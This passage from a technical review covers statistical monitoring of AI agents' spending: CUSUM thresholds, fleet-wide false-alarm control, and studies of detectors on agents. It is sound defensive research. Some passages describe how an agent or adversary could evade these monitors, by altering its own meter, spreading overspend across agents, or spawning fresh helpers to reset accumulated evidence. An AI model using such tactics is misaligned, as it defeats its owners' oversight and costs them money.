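In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) study attacks on systems such as those that run factories and power grids. They assume the attacker knows the model of normal behaviour, the statistical test and its threshold, and always stays below that threshold. Security researchers usually compare detectors by the share of attacks they catch, but every detector catches zero attacks of this kind, so that measure cannot rank them. Urbina and colleagues instead plot the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it permits less harm at the same rate of false alarms.

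Urbina and colleagues tried this on a room-sized water-treatment plant. The attacker falsified the reading of a tank's water level so that it rose more slowly than the real level. The controller would close the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so a hidden difference of 0.3 metres was enough to cause a flood. In 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average, a test of single readings could prevent an overflow only with very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. The CUSUM could prevent an overflow with a threshold that gave an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. It also permitted less harm than the single-reading test on data from a large American water utility and in nearly all settings of a simulated power grid. Most of the earlier work they surveyed had used tests of single readings.

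Until a CUSUM raises an alarm, the standardised readings over any n hours add up to less than h + kn, because otherwise the CUSUM would have reached its threshold, h. With a Shewhart limit, they can add up to almost 3n without an alarm. The table applies both bounds to a year of the $4 agent's spending and also gives the largest average loss from a constant overspend. The CUSUM in the last row has a much lower allowance, chosen to minimise that loss.

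| Detector | Average time to false alarm (hours) | Largest average loss, constant overspend | Most a year without an alarm can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ limit | 741 | $87 | $26,300 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 938 | $43 | $4,390 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.055, h = 18.7 | 938 | $24 | $500 |

The limits in the last column apply however the excess varies from hour to hour, but an agent could come close to them only with complete control over its readings. Urbina and colleagues found that an attacker who falsifies a sensor can be certain of staying below the threshold, while one who manipulates a pump or generator risks crossing it because other influences on the plant are hard to predict. An agent that can alter its own meter is like the first attacker, and one that merely spends too much is like the second, since the next customer's letter may be long. The limits also apply to each detector separately,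 so an adversary who spreads the spending over several agents can exceed them in total.

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 adds only $5 to the yearly bound. The allowance matters far more than the threshold against an adversary with this much control, but both matter against a steady overspend.

Better predictions of normal behaviour also reduce the possible harm. In another part of the water plant, Urbina and colleagues' attacker tried to make the water dangerously acidic by lowering its pH below 5. This took less than three minutes when the detector used either of two simpler models of the process, and more than five minutes when it used the most detailed one. For an agent, every dollar figure in the table is proportional to the standard deviation of the readings. So if half of the variance were common to the agent and four peers, subtracting the peers' average spending would cut the $43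 loss to about $34.

### Several allowances, long totals and random audits

The CUSUM with an allowance of 0.055 is the best of the three for slow overspending. According to Siegmund's formula, it keeps the average loss from a constant overspend of any size to about $24, the lowest that Ramtin and colleagues' limit permits. But it takes about 20 hours to detect an overspend of $1 an hour, twice as long as the textbook version. It also depends heavily on an accurate baseline. A mean estimated from two weeks of hourly readings is typically off by 5.5 cents, this detector's entire allowance. If the estimate is too low by that much, the average time to a false alarm falls from 938 hours to about 400. A legitimate increase in spending of 5.5 cents an hour has the same effect.

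An owner can run a sensitive CUSUM and a fast one side by side. To keep the combined rate of false alarms at roughly one every 938 hours, each must average about 1,876 hours between false alarms. The fast one then has a threshold of 5.7 and detects a $1 overspend in 11.7 hours instead of 10.3. The sensitive one has an allowance of 0.039 and limits the average loss to $33. The benefit increases with the time between false alarms. At one false alarm every 14 months, the pair reduces the largest average loss from $290 to about $110 and takes less than an hour and a half longer to detect a $1 overspend.

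Adding more CUSUMs between these two would cover intermediate sizes better but require still higher thresholds. The generalised likelihood ratio considers every size at once. It raises an alarm when the readings since some starting point add up to more than √(2gn), where g is its threshold and n is the number of readings. That limit is a parabola on a graph of the running total. Knoth points out this equivalence and argues that practitioners should use the method more in routine monitoring. With g = 8, the $4 agent could exceed its baseline by at most $40 over 100 hours and $400 over 10,000 hours without an alarm. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would allow $55 and about $5,000. An owner who considers only recent starting points to save computation loses part of this protection.

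A monthly total is a cruder check, but it needs no change-point software. Over a 30-day month the $4 agent normally spends $2,880, with a standard deviation of about $27 if its hours are independent. An alarm set at $44 above normal would go off falsely about once in 20 months. For the CUSUM with a threshold of 7.35, the worst overspend was 8 cents an hour, which went undetected for five months on average and cost $290. The monthly check would catch it in 69 per cent of full months, so an overspend that began on the first of a month would cost about $83 on average. The check does little against a fast runaway, which could do all its damage before the month ends.

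Monthly totals also magnify errors that matter little from hour to hour, and lowering the alarm threshold does not correct them. An hourly baseline that is 5.5 cents too low makes a normal month look $40 too expensive, which is almost enough to set off the alarm. If spending in successive hours has a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of the monthly total rises from $27 to about $64, and an overspend has to be 2.4 times as large to stand out as clearly.

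Random audits can catch small overspends without having to detect a statistical change in spending. The owner picks hours at random and checks what the agent bought and whether its work required it. If the owner audits one hour in 100, and an audit recognises unjustified spending half the time, the mean delay before detection is 200 hours, whatever the size of the overspend. Adding these audits to the textbook CUSUM would reduce the largest average loss from $43 to about $21. The hours have to be unpredictable, since an agent that knew the schedule could overspend at other times.

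If each audit takes $20 of an engineer's time, auditing one hour in 100 costs $200 per 1,000 hours. That is many times what the audits could save on the agent that spends $4 an hour. On the agent that spends $400 an hour, they could save more than $2,000 each time a slow overspend occurs.

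## Monitoring many agents at once

A company that runs 1,000 agents and gives each one the textbook CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) will get about 26 false alarms a day. The agents produce 24,000 hourly readings a day, and a false alarm comes every 938 readings on average. Higher thresholds solve this problem but make detection moderately slower. Separate detectors also miss an excess that is spread thinly over many agents. Catching it requires combining the agents' readings, which works well only if their costs don't rise and fall together.

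### Thresholds for a thousand agents

For a fleet of 1,000 agents to average one false alarm a week, each agent can average only one every 168,000 hours, or about 19 years. Siegmund's formula gives a threshold of about 10.2 for this rate. Raising the threshold to that level makes false alarms 179 times rarer but only doubles the mean delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation, from 10.3 hours to 20.7.

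Lorden's law predicts that the delay grows by about 10.4 readings, because the logarithm of 179 is 5.2 and I is 0.5 for this shift. A fleet ten times as large would add another 4.6 hours. A Shewhart limit would have to rise from 3 to 4.38 standard deviations, which would increase its mean delay from 44 hours to about 115 days.

The law holds only for overspending above the allowance. If one of the $4 agents overspends by 15 cents an hour, the higher threshold raises the mean detection delay from 284 hours to about 16 months and the loss from $43 to $1,700.

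Skewed data also cause more trouble when thresholds are high. If costs follow an exponential distribution, a threshold of 10.2 gives each agent a false alarm every 4,000 hours, or six a day across the fleet. Restoring the weekly rate requires a threshold of about 16.6, which adds roughly 13 hours to the delay. With a single agent and the textbook threshold, the same skew added only about five hours.

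### What the person handling the alarms can expect

The share of alarms that are false depends on how often agents run away as well as on the false-alarm rate. Suppose each agent runs away once in 10,000 hours, so that the fleet has about 17 runaways a week. Then 91 per cent of alarms are false with the textbook threshold, compared with 6 per cent with the higher one, which produces one false alarm a week. If runaways were a hundred times rarer, 86 per cent of alarms would be false even with the higher threshold.

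Statisticians have proposed several quantities to control instead. The examples in the table assume a limit of 5 per cent where one applies.

| Quantity controlled | What the owner can expect | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time to false alarm for each agent | A predictable number of false alarms a day, in proportion to the size of the fleet | Nearly all alarms may be false |
| Time to false alarm for the fleet | One false alarm a week on average, however many agents there are | Most alarms are false if runaways are rare |
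| Chance of any false alarm in a window | No false alarm in 19 weeks out of 20 | Detection takes longer |
| False discovery rate at a fixed time | Of the agents flagged at noon on Monday, at most 5 per cent are normal on average | The first alarm may be far less reliable |
| False discovery rate relative to waiting time | The same 5 per cent, even if the owner acts on the first alarm of the week | The limit loosens as the expected wait grows |
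| Share of runaways among agents still running | Few runaways remain in operation | The owner may switch off many normal agents |

The third row is the sequential family-wise error rate from *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026), which sets the thresholds by simulation. A fleet that averages one false alarm a week has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in any given week. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent means raising each agent's threshold by about 3, which adds six hours to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. The last row comes from *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams* (Chen and Li, 2019). Their method assumes that a flagged stream is switched off permanently, and it requires a prior for when changes happen.

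The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged agents that are in fact normal. It is probably the closest measure to what the person handling the alarms cares about, but it conflicts with the usual practice of setting thresholds by the average time to false alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that a detector for which this average is finite will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing ever changes. If an owner acts on the first alarm and no agent has changed, every flagged agent is normal, so the worst-case false discovery rate is 100 per cent.

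Their simulations show how misleading a fixed-time guarantee can be. They simulated 100 streams in which nothing changed and applied an earlier rule by Gandy and Lau, which was designed to keep the rate at 5 per cent at any fixed time. The rule flagged a stream in about 5 per cent of runs at readings 100, 200 and 400, as intended. But in 91 per cent of runs it flagged one at some point in the first 400 readings.

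Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore divide the false discovery rate by the expected monitoring time and limit the result, which they call "error over patience". To apply their rule to N agents, the program keeps a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R for each one and sorts the values from largest to smallest. It flags the top r agents, where r is the largest number for which the r-th value is at least

N / (αr)

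To keep the false discovery rate at 5 per cent for any report made within a week, the owner sets α to 0.05/168. In a fleet of 1,000, a single agent is then reported only if its R reaches 3.36 million, but ten agents are reported together if each has an R of at least 336,000. For a shift of one standard deviation, the lower threshold brings detection forward by about 4.6 hours.

If the program flags r agents, each flagged agent has an R of at least N/(αr), so 1/r is at most αR/N. Summing over the wrongly flagged agents, their share of all flagged agents is at most α/N times the sum of R over all normal agents. While an agent behaves normally, its R grows by at most 1 per reading on average, so the expected sum is at most N times the expected monitoring time. The false discovery rate is therefore at most α times the expected monitoring time. The proof does not assume that the agents are independent.

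The new rule is slower than separate detectors but raises far fewer false alarms. In another simulation with 100 streams, separate detectors without a correction for the number of streams raised a false alarm in 97 per cent of runs without a change, compared with 3 per cent for the new rule. When half the streams rose by half a standard deviation, the new rule took 77 readings to flag 80 per cent of them, the separate detectors took 68, and a rule that required the highest threshold of every stream took 112.

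### An excess spread over many agents

If each of the 1,000 agents spends 10 cents an hour too much, or 0.1 standard deviations, the fleet wastes $100 an hour. With a threshold of 10.2, a given agent's CUSUM would take about three years to raise an alarm. The fleet as a whole would produce an alarm every 27 hours instead of once a week, but anyone who investigated one would find an agent spending only 10 cents an hour more than normal.

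The excess is obvious in the fleet's total. If the agents are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is √1,000 × $1, or about $32. The extra $100 is 3.2 standard deviations. A Shewhart limit on the total, set to give one false alarm a week, would detect the excess in 1.3 hours on average.

Monitoring total spending is a poor way to detect a runaway when only a few agents overspend. If m of N agents each rise by δ standard deviations, the total rises by mδ/√N of its own standard deviations. One agent that overspends by $10 an hour would set off its own CUSUM within about two hours, but it would raise the total by only 0.3 standard deviations.

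Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposed adding up the agents' CUSUMs instead of their costs. In a plain total, a cheap hour at one agent cancels an expensive hour at another. A CUSUM never falls below zero, so normal agents cannot cancel much of the evidence from the affected ones. Chan (2017), in *Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data*, notes that this method also doesn't require the agents to change at the same moment. In the example of 10 cents per agent, the sum of CUSUMs would take roughly two hours to detect the change.

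Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, used simulation to compare ways of combining CUSUMs. They simulated 100 independent streams, with the affected ones rising by one standard deviation, and set every method to average 5,000 readings between false alarms. The table shows the mean delay, in readings, for some of their methods. The first row gives calculated delays for a CUSUM of the plain total, tuned for ten affected streams.

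| Streams affected | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM of the total | 1,600 | 235 | 61 | 13.7 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of all CUSUMs | 52.1 | 21.8 | 14.7 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Sum of the ten largest CUSUMs | 34.1 | 15.5 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Sum of the parts above 4.6 | 25.2 | 13.8 | 11.1 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Largest CUSUM | 23.3 | 16.3 | 14.4 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 9.5 | 8.7 |

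The largest CUSUM works best when a single agent runs away, and the plain total works best when a change affects every agent. Mei proved that the sum of CUSUMs comes close to the shortest possible delay for every combination of affected streams, but only as false alarms become very rare. At 5,000 readings, the sum of CUSUMs takes more than twice as long as the largest CUSUM to find one affected stream.

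The fourth row is a good compromise for an owner who can't predict how many agents will be affected. The program subtracts 4.6 from each CUSUM and adds up the positive results. A normal agent's CUSUM exceeds 4.6 at most 1 per cent of the time, so the subtraction removes most of the noise. The delay is at most four readings longer than that of the best method in the table.

Running a separate detector for every possible set of affected agents is impractical, since 1,000 agents have about 10³⁰¹ such sets. Estimating each agent's shift from the data also increases the evidence required. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound on that evidence of log γ plus (K/2) log log γ, where K is the number of streams. For 100 streams and γ = 5,000, the first term is 8.5 and the second is about 107. The bound is only accurate for much larger γ, but it suggests that an owner with many agents should assume a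 plausible size of shift instead of estimating one for each agent.

Running the total and the largest CUSUM side by side is simpler. If each averages one false alarm every two weeks, the fleet still has about one a week, and the largest CUSUM takes only 1.4 hours longer to detect a shift of one standard deviation. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) combines two such tests by converting each into a p-value (the probability of evidence at least as strong if nothing has changed) and averaging cot(πp) over the two. If the total has a p-value of 0.0001 and the maximum has one of 0.4, the combined p-value is about 0.0002, so the uninformative test weakens the evidence only slightly.

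Totals and sums show that something in the fleet has changed, but not which agents are responsible. Helm and colleagues note the same limitation in their chart for a whole group of agents, and add that charts for individual agents would bring back the problem of multiple false alarms. In a test by Dandapanthula and Ramdas with 50 streams, half of which rose by 0.4 standard deviations, the sum of CUSUMs raised an alarm after 8 readings and the largest CUSUM after 27. An owner can therefore use the sum as an early warning and wait for the individual CUSUMs to identify the agents.

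### Shared causes

Adding up agents' costs helps only to the extent that their random variation cancels out. If any two agents' costs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is N + N(N − 1)ρ times that of one agent. A correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice between two agents, raises the standard deviation of the fleet's hourly total from $32 to $105, so the $100 excess is less than one standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.1, the excess is 0.3 standard deviations, and adding more agents barely helps because the excess cannot exceed δ/√ρ standard deviations of the total.

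An owner who wrongly assumes the agents are independent will also set the limit too low. With a correlation of 0.01 between agents, a limit meant to give one false alarm a week would give about five a day.

Correlation of this kind, caused by customer demand, comes and goes, but a price change or a common model update shifts every agent's spending at once and permanently. If the model provider raises prices by 5 per cent, each agent that costs $4 an hour will cost 20 cents an hour more. That adds $200 an hour to the fleet's total, or 6.3 standard deviations, so a monitor on the total raises an alarm immediately. Individual CUSUMs with a threshold of 10.2 start to produce one alarm across the fleet every five hours. An update that adds $1 an hour per agent would set off nearly all 1,000 CUSUMs within a few days.

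Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't prevent this flood of alarms, because the spending of every flagged agent really has changed. It does work when the shared variation comes and goes. In *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, Lee, Chen and Li (2025) simulated 100 streams with a common random component and a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent. The rate under their basic rule never exceeded 1.3 per cent. A version that uses the positive correlation between streams came much closer to the target, at 8.1 per cent, and roughly halved the number of readings for which changed streams went unflagged.

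Liu and colleagues consider the independence assumption less restrictive than it looks, because an owner can first model the shared variation and then monitor the residuals. With agents, some of the shared variation is easy to remove. Costing tokens at constant prices removes the effect of a price rise, and a forecast based on the number of letters from customers removes much of the effect of demand.

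Subtracting the fleet's average, as with the peer-group baselines described earlier, is riskier. If all 1,000 agents overspend by 10 cents each, the subtraction removes the whole excess along with the shared noise. To detect an excess spread across many agents, an owner needs to account for shared changes in spending with information from outside the fleet, such as price lists, release dates or customer counts.

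### Grouping by owner, task and parent agent

Monitoring can also cover groups of agents that are likely to go wrong together. Suppose one department runs 20 of the 1,000 agents, and a bad prompt makes each of them overspend by 50 cents an hour. The excess is 0.3 standard deviations of the fleet's total and would take more than 30 hours to detect there. With a separate CUSUM for each agent, the first of the 20 would trigger an alarm after about a day. In the department's own total, the excess is 2.2 standard deviations, and a CUSUM would detect it in about four hours, assuming 50 departments of equal size, each with its own CUSUM, and one false alarm a week among all of them.

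The same agents can also be grouped by task, to catch a faulty tool, or by model, to catch an update. Each additional set of groups requires somewhat higher thresholds. When three sets share the same weekly allowance of false alarms, a shift of one standard deviation takes about two more readings to detect.

Grouping by parent agent matters most when agents delegate. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that writes a financial report by delegating the search for company filings to a second agent, the extraction of figures to a third and the analysis to a fourth. They warn of a "problem of many hands", in which responsibility becomes difficult to trace through a large system of agents. Spending becomes difficult to trace in the same way. If a parent starts 50 helpers instead of three, each helper may cost a normal amount, and only the total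 for the parent and all its descendants is abnormal.

A helper created during a run has no earlier readings from which to estimate a baseline. It may also finish within minutes, before even a self-starting CUSUM has enough data. The owner can instead treat all helpers of the same type as one stream and record each helper's total cost as a single reading when it finishes. The baseline then comes from earlier helpers that did the same kind of job. A helper that never finishes adds no reading to the stream, so it needs a separate check.

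An agent can also escape detection by handing its work to a new helper, because the helper's CUSUM normally starts at zero and the accumulated evidence is lost. If a parent replaced its helper every eight hours while overspending by $1 an hour, each sum would usually reach only about 4, far below a threshold of 10.2. This could happen without intent to evade, since some harnesses routinely start new helpers to keep the context short. Adding every helper's spending to its parent's CUSUM preserves the evidence.

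Lee and colleagues designed their method for streams that join and leave, so it may suit fleets whose agents start helpers. Its guarantee holds as long as the number of active streams has a fixed maximum and the decision to add a stream reveals nothing further about that stream's future readings. Delegation can violate the second condition. For example, if a parent agent starts a helper because it has found a very long document, the decision carries information about the helper's resource use that isn't in the owner's meter readings. The method also requires the distribution of normal resource use, which nobody has yet for a new type of helper.

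Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe a related problem with two streams, where the second always shows the first one's next reading. A detector that is valid for the first stream alone may lose its guarantee when the observer can see both. Similarly, a parent agent's request for ten helpers signals their resource use in advance. If the owner's program uses that request to decide when to report, the helpers' baseline must also account for it.

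## Tests on agents and language-model systems

Most of the delays and losses so far were calculated from formulas, and few researchers have tested detectors on agents. Two studies from 2026 measured how well automatic rules catch unjustified spending, but neither used a CUSUM. Other researchers have run a CUSUM on language models to monitor the quality of answers. The data from Helm and colleagues' simulated agents were also answers, not costs. No published study appears to compare a CUSUM with a simple threshold on agents' spending at equal false-alarm rates.

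### Stopping a context that grows too fast

Zhang and colleagues ran agents based on models from six families, with tools that returned inflated results. They priced 69 attack sessions and nine ordinary ones at the providers' list prices. The ordinary sessions cost at most 2.5 cents each. The attack sessions cost 82 cents on average and up to $3.40, and 51 of them cost more than 10 cents.

Their main defence is a growth monitor, which compares the length of each new prompt with that of the previous one before the model is called. At the moderate setting, it stops the agent if the prompt has grown by more than 10,000 tokens, or if the growth exceeds both 2,000 tokens and three times the length of the first prompt. A single 11,000-token document would trigger it, but an agent that starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step never would, however long the task. Because the monitor tests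 each increase separately, it is a Shewhart limit on growth per call, with fixed numbers in place of an estimated baseline.

Alongside the monitor, three caps limit prompt tokens, tool calls and total cost. The cost cap is 10 cents at the moderate setting. When the researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against all four rules, the rules stopped every attack at the strict, moderate and relaxed settings.

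The growth monitor was responsible for most of the early stops. Without it, four of the six kinds of attack ran until the fourth to sixth call instead of the second, and another ran until the fifth instead of the third. For these five kinds, the amount that got through before the stop, including the call that triggered it, rose by a factor of 4.2 to 14.7, while removing any one of the caps changed nothing. Removing the monitor made no difference for the sixth kind, which spreads its calls over several tools.

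The caps mattered more against attacks designed to avoid rapid growth. Zhang and colleagues used their knowledge of the thresholds to construct seven sequences, including a control with rapid growth. The monitor caught only the control. The cap on tool calls caught four sequences that grew slowly or spread their work, the cap on tokens caught one that began with a very long prompt, and the cost cap caught one that produced long outputs. The monitor could not have detected the long outputs because it measures only the model's input.

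On ordinary work the monitor gave two false alarms in 1,050 sessions, or 0.19 per cent. Both came from sessions with an unusually short first prompt, which makes the ratio rule sensitive. Setting a minimum length for the first prompt removed both false alarms and raised the average leakage from 4.13 to 5.05 per cent. Each session had at most eight turns, so the original rate was at best one false alarm in about 3,700 readings. The researchers ran the same 210 scenarios on five combinations of model and provider, so the sessions varied less than 1,050 separate scenarios would have.

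Zhang and colleagues also compared the adjusted monitor with a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens. Neither gave a false alarm in the 1,050 sessions, and both stopped all six kinds of attack. The monitor stopped them after 2.33 calls on average and let through 5.1 per cent, while the ceiling took 4.67 calls and let through 26.1 per cent. This is the closest to a fair test of change detection against a simple limit on agents' resource use. It favours change detection, but most of the attacks became evident on the second call. The attacks were also recorded, so they could not respond to the monitor as a live attacker might.

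In live tests, the rules stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call. A provider's request-size limit stopped the other two. The monitor's calculation takes about three microseconds, so computing time is not an obstacle.

The caps did more harm to legitimate work than the monitor did. The moderate limit on consecutive turns with tool calls interrupted all 60 ordinary workflows in a set with eight to twelve steps each. When that limit applied only if the context was also growing abnormally, it interrupted none of them, but the 10-cent cap still stopped seven. In another set of 24 workflows, 13 finished under a fixed 10-cent cap, and 22 finished under a schedule that released up to 16 cents as the host program verified the agent's progress. The larger budget could explain the whole difference, since all nine workflows that the fixed cap interrupted had already passed nine of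 their ten milestones.

### Limits fitted to each agent's payments

An agent can overspend as its context grows, but one with a wallet can also pay too much, too often or for the wrong thing. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested their own detectors for such payments on 20 classes of fraud and misuse. Both work for Gordon AI, which sells services in this market. The test traffic is synthetic, but its prices and failure rates come from 1,647 paid services and 1,068 real payments.

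The detectors' thresholds were fitted to clean training sessions with the aim of flagging at most 10 per cent of sessions for review. The detectors flagged 6.5 per cent of 1,821 new clean sessions, and 7.6 and 7.2 per cent in two repetitions with new agents and new traffic. The table shows the results most relevant to runaway spending.

| Kind of session | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,821 | 6.5% |
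| Payment above the agent's limit | 29 | 90% |
| Payments that ratchet upwards | 26 | 89% |
| Large payment split into small ones | 30 | 53% |
| Too many payments in a short time | 37 | 11% |
| Seller charges more than quoted | 36 | 3% |
| Accidental double payment | 533 | 99% |

The detectors for ratcheting and for payments above the limit compare each payment with the agent's own spending history. Their success supports giving each agent its own baseline, because no fixed amount separates good payments from bad in the benchmark, where a five-cent payment exceeds one agent's limit but is ordinary for another.

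The margin of error for a class of about 30 sessions is 19 percentage points, so the detectors might catch anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters of split payments. The result for rapid payments is even weaker. The detectors flagged four of the 37 sessions, but they would have about a one-in-five chance of flagging four or more in 37 clean sessions. An agent in a loop also produces a burst of payments. The CUSUM for counts described earlier was designed to detect such a change, but the benchmark does not include that detector.

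By contrast, the detectors flagged almost every accidental double payment. In the generated traffic, about a fifth of payments fail, and agents usually retry them, often paying twice. The detector catches these duplicates by matching the identifier of the original request, so it needs no statistics about amounts. Retry loops are the largest group in Khan's catalogue, and a harness that counted repeated requests might stop many of them in the same way. It would miss an agent that rewrites its request at every attempt.

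Detection did no better on eight of the 20 classes than on clean traffic. One of the eight, in which a seller delivers a cheaper service than the agent paid for, is a control that no detector in the benchmark could recognise. Overcharging is hard to detect because honest sellers' prices also vary. In clean traffic, 14.6 per cent of purchases cost at least 15 per cent more than the quoted price, while dishonest sellers added between 15 and 70 per cent. A single purchase is therefore weak evidence of overcharging, but a CUSUM kept for each seller could accumulate evidence over many purchases.

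The benchmark does not show whether that kind of accumulation would help. Srivastava and Paul scored every detector twice, once erasing its history after each session and once keeping it. The results agreed to three decimal places for every class, presumably because each misuse happens within one session and the test includes no case like an agent that spends slightly too much for weeks.

The test shows how false alarms accumulate when an owner runs several detectors. Seven detectors, each set to flag 10 per cent of clean sessions, together flagged 47 per cent of them. Seven independent detectors would have flagged 52 per cent (1 − 0.9⁷). To keep the total at 10 per cent, each independent detector could flag only about 1.5 per cent. Srivastava and Paul avoided the problem by setting one threshold on the detectors' combined score.

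The share of misuse the detectors caught depended on that threshold. They caught 26 per cent at a review rate of 1 per cent, 44 per cent at 5 or 10 per cent, and 69 per cent at 20 per cent. Even a 1 per cent review rate may be too high when the median payment is 0.7 cents, because a human review costs far more than that.

### How much accumulation helps

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) provides evidence about accumulation from a different problem, detecting when a language model starts to invent facts. Itkin treats that moment as a change point. The data are 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contain at least one hallucination marked by human annotators. For each token, a program computes 33 features, such as the probability the model gave to that token, and turns them into a score. Itkin set the detectors to average 100 tokens between false alarms.

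| Score and detector | Mean delay when caught (tokens) | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, threshold on each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score, threshold on each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network carries information from token to token, so it accumulates evidence even without a CUSUM. To separate the causes of the improvement, Itkin also ran a CUSUM on the nonlinear score. The fastest detector was 19.3 tokens faster than the slowest. The better score accounts for 12.9 of those tokens and accumulation for 4.5, less than a quarter of the gain. The network's additional use of context accounts for the other 1.9, which is within the margin of error.

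A CUSUM that assumed every feature was normally distributed took about 41 tokens to detect the change, longer than the linear score with a plain threshold, because it was adding up the wrong evidence. For an agent's owner, this suggests that a good measure, such as estimated dollars adjusted for the task, may matter more than the choice of detector.

The delays in the table exclude the onsets each detector missed, which makes the CUSUM look better than it was. It reacted faster than the threshold on the nonlinear score but caught only 24 per cent of the onsets, compared with the threshold's 40 per cent. When Itkin counted each missed onset as a delay to the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The permitted false-alarm rate was also high. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, a typical clean text of about 120 tokens would produce more than one on average.

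### When a provider gets worse

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, used a CUSUM to decide when to stop buying from a provider. Many companies serve the same open models at different prices, and some serve them badly. On one mathematics benchmark, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 56 to 96 per cent depending on the provider. The researchers' program sends questions to the cheapest provider that has passed a test and keeps grading its answers.

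Each graded answer is a reading. In a typical case, the CUSUM is set to detect a fall of ten percentage points in accuracy, for example from 96 to 86 per cent. A wrong answer then adds log(0.14/0.04), or 1.25, to the sum, and a right one subtracts 0.11. The threshold is log 100, or 4.6, so four wrong answers in a row set off the alarm. If accuracy fell to 56 per cent, the alarm would come after about nine answers. False alarms would be at least 100 answers apart on average, by the guarantee described earlier, if the estimate of normal accuracy is right.

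The researchers replayed recorded answers in simulations where an initially good provider deteriorated. A program that retested all providers every 400 questions sent 17.3 per cent of questions to a provider below the required accuracy. Adding the monitor cut that share to 0.45 per cent and raised the total cost by 24 per cent. Part of the improvement came from a second check in the monitor, which compares the provider's recent accuracy with that of its competitors. The program without the monitor also gathered no information between tests. The experiment therefore shows the value of continuous monitoring, but not that a CUSUM detects deterioration better than a simple threshold would.

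The full detector handled gradual declines less well. In a separate test, it sent 5.3 per cent of questions to a provider below the standard when quality declined slowly, compared with 1.3 per cent for the best alternative method. When quality declined abruptly, the two methods were almost equal, at 1.3 and 1.4 per cent. The CUSUM in the example starts to trend upwards only when accuracy falls below about 92 per cent, so a decline from 96 to 93 would leave it near zero. An agent that overspends by less than the allowance can go undetected for the same reason. However, when weighted by how far each provider fell short, the losses from a gradual decline were the same for both methods.

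He and colleagues also ran the program on real traffic for 36 hours, with 538 questions and 12 providers. No provider deteriorated, so the CUSUM has not yet been tested on a real collapse. The run produced false alarms because the program assessed some providers on too few answers. The minimum was 12, and for a provider with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, an estimate from 12 answers is typically off by about nine points, which is nearly as large as the fall the detector is designed to detect. The researchers raised the minimum to 20 and added confidence intervals.

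Providers sometimes change the models they serve. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports daily checks of 53 model services over 23 days, which found lasting changes in the output of eight. At that rate, an agent that relies on one such service would encounter a change about every five months. A changed model may write longer answers or take more steps, so an owner who sees an alarm about spending should also check whether the model has changed.

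### The nearest comparison on agents

Shukla's *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) comes closest to testing change-point statistics on runaway resource use by agents. Shukla simulated the logs of agents that modernise software, check data and write credit memos, then inserted four kinds of anomaly, including sudden rises in tool use. The detectors were fixed thresholds, a moving average, a joint test of several measures, and a combination of the last two.

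The main table of results covers agents that stray from their instructions, not rises in cost. Fixed thresholds took 12.3 seconds to detect this and had a false-positive rate of 4.5 per cent. The moving average took 9.8 seconds, with a rate of 2.8 per cent, and the combination took 5.6 seconds, with a rate of 0.9 per cent. Because the faster methods also had fewer false positives, matching the rates would not reverse their order by speed. Each figure is an average of only ten runs. According to the article, the combination beat fixed thresholds by 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all kinds of anomaly, which is inconsistent with the 6.7-second difference in the table.

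Shukla uses the moving average as a baseline, and the alarm depends on how far the latest score lies from it, unlike in the detector that Roberts introduced. With the recommended weight of 0.25, the average absorbs three quarters of a lasting rise within five readings. The rise therefore soon stops registering as a deviation, as it would with any short rolling baseline.

A blog post at tianpan.co (2026) suggests running a CUSUM on an agent's rate of token use to catch stolen keys. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes one for groups of agents, with a threshold that adjusts itself to hold the long-run rate of false alarms at a chosen level. A threshold that keeps adjusting during a runaway may rise along with it, which is also the fault of a rolling baseline.

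### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct comparison would start from logs of agents in ordinary use that record the time, price and token count of each call. Each run should stay whole, with its calls in their original order, because shuffling them would destroy the correlation that makes spending hard to monitor. After someone has checked the logs for runaways, the earliest part would be used to estimate the baselines, the next part to set the thresholds and the last part for testing.

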